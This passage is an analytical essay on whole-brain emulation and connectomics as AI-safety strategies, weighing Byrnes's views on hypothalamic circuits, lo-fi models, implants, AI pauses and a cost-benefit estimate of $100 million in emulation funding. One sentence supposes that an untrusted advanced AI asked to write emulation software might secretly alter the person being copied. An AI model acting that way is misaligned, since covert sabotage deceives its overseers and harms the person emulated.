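*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) offers a way to separate safer brain research from more dangerous brain research. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, among other functions, largely determine what a person finds rewarding or painful. Byrnes thinks human social instincts, such as compassion, depend on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

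He wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. Otherwise, developers could have a powerful brain-like learning algorithm without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is proceeding in the opposite order because most researchers with a talent for algorithms prefer to study the cortex.

A connectome should help more with the part Byrnes considers neglected. Like a list of a trained network's weights, a map of the cortex mostly shows what was learned and little about how. The hypothalamus, by contrast, contains many specialised circuits whose wiring is good evidence of what they do. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and said that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries.

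Byrnes described the hope of getting emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic", because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AGI first. He added that emulation might follow AGI closely if human connectomes were already available, but that it might still take years if, for example, memories didn't transfer cleanly to a form that suits computer chips or the scan had missed something essential.

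His position has direct links to Foresight's workshops. The first two groups he recommended, E11 Bio and Eon, both later received attention or money from Foresight. He supports Eon's effort to map brains but doubts that it can turn the maps into emulations. Payne's talk at Berkeley, *Connectomics & AI Safety @ Whole Brain Emulation Workshop 2024* (2024), covered the same subject.

By 2026 Byrnes agreed with the essay's main point, that an organisation trying to create true human emulations would probably do harm. He still counted certain connectomics projects among the work he was most enthusiastic about. In 2023 he had thought it "not crazy" to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s, but in 2026 he was talking about 2040, 2050 or later. The essay's author replied that a whole-brain map would include the cortex, and doubted that it would help much with alignment.

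Byrnes seems right that one more map of the cortex would give AI developers little, since they already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it and decades of research papers. But the benefit he expects depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. The previous year's *My AGI safety research* says that nobody knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it and so create AGI.

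In 2023 he also expected language models to level off before they could radically change the world. They were still improving quickly in late 2026. If AGI develops from them, a map of the hypothalamus would be less dangerous than the essay warns and less useful than Byrnes hopes. Developers would have to translate the circuits for compassion into a system built on quite different principles.

### Lo-fi models and implants

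Participants at the 2024 workshop expected lo-fi models and brain-computer interfaces to help sooner than a full copy of a brain. Their estimates allow earlier dates than for hi-fi emulation, but later than OpenAI's target. If lo-fi researchers have to finish mouse and macaque models first, the human model would not be ready until about 2040.

The essay's complaint about filling gaps with machine learning also applies most to lo-fi emulation, which would use machine learning for nearly the whole brain. Byrnes is less worried, because he thinks a model that only reproduces what a person already knows adds little to existing language models. He thinks the danger begins when the model can work out something new. But alignment research requires working out new things, so a lo-fi model that could do it would raise the concern he describes.

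According to the essay, some risk from BCI research would be acceptable if implants could make people much more intelligent, but it is unclear how they would. Byrnes shares the Berkeley participants' worry that enhanced people would also speed up AI.

Implants and scanners could still supply data about human motives before anyone copies a brain. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the best methods may reach only the outer layers of the brain, while the circuits Byrnes cares about are deep inside. Another replied that ultrasound can already map blood vessels throughout the head, and that Merge Labs is trying to make it much more precise. If that works, it would be a faster way to study those circuits in living people than waiting for a human connectome, though it would not show the circuits' wiring.

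### If governments or companies slowed AI down

The case for emulation improves if AI development pauses. In September, *Two labs urge a slowdown as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. Four days later, *OpenAI opens a window onto AI's hidden misbehavior* (Linford, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had rejected calls to force a safety pause.

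A pause would have to last long enough. If it has the same chance of collapsing every month and an average length of L years, the chance that it survives for T years is

e^(−T / L)

A pause with an average length of five years would have a 5% chance of lasting the fifteen years that the Berkeley group allowed for hi-fi emulation. It would have an 82% chance of lasting one year, roughly the time given in the LessWrong memo for emulation with help from very advanced AI. A pause would therefore help emulation most if it began when AI was already extremely capable. But people would presumably have paused because they did not trust the AI, and they would be asking it to write the software for a human mind. They would need a way to check that it had not changed the person it was copying.

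Some supporters see emulation as the safest thing to fund once AGI research is illegal, but the essay's author considers emulation research to be AGI research. A pause is hard to maintain if researchers keep finding new algorithms that need little computing power, and a partial emulation could be a source of them. A government that wanted both a pause and an emulation programme would have to restrict publication, whereas Foresight's October 2026 rules require grantees to publish everything.

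### Nine days gained and one day lost

The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work. A connectome finished early would help only if it had recorded the right molecules, and nobody can identify those without knowing the brain's learning rules.

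The author assumes that the time saved matters only during a pause that would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulation was ready. If emulation takes T months, arriving Δ months earlier matters with a probability of at most

Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The author lowers this to 0.3%, since a pause is unlikely to have the ideal length. The remaining inputs are guesses: a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that politics then permits a pause, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if the emulation arrives in time. Multiplied together:

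0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10^−6

On these figures, spending $100 million lowers the risk by three in a million. Someone who thought a pause was five times as likely would get fifteen in a million, so the estimate is no more reliable than the guesses behind it.

In reply to fears that the research would hasten AGI, the author estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so by this estimate spending $100 million on the research would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. The author gives a range of 0.2 to 4 days and calls the effect negligible.

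An average of one day could conceal a worse risk, since a 1 in 1,800 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years gives the same average. The calculation also treats emulation research as no more useful to AI developers than the average neuroscience project, but the essay's author would say that emulation research aims directly at what those developers want.

Even if the estimate is right, the day is negligible only in comparison with something larger, and the benefit on the other side is three in a million. The two are equal if an extra year before AGI would lower existential risk by

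(3 × 10^−6) / (0.8 / 365) ≈ 0.0014

or about 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who thinks another year of alignment research is worth more than that should conclude, from the memo's own numbers, that the $100 million would do more harm than good. Many people who worry about AGI value a year far more highly. The balance could still favour a project that gave AI developers much less than average, such as a map of the hypothalamus, or one that helped with alignment without waiting for a finished emulation.
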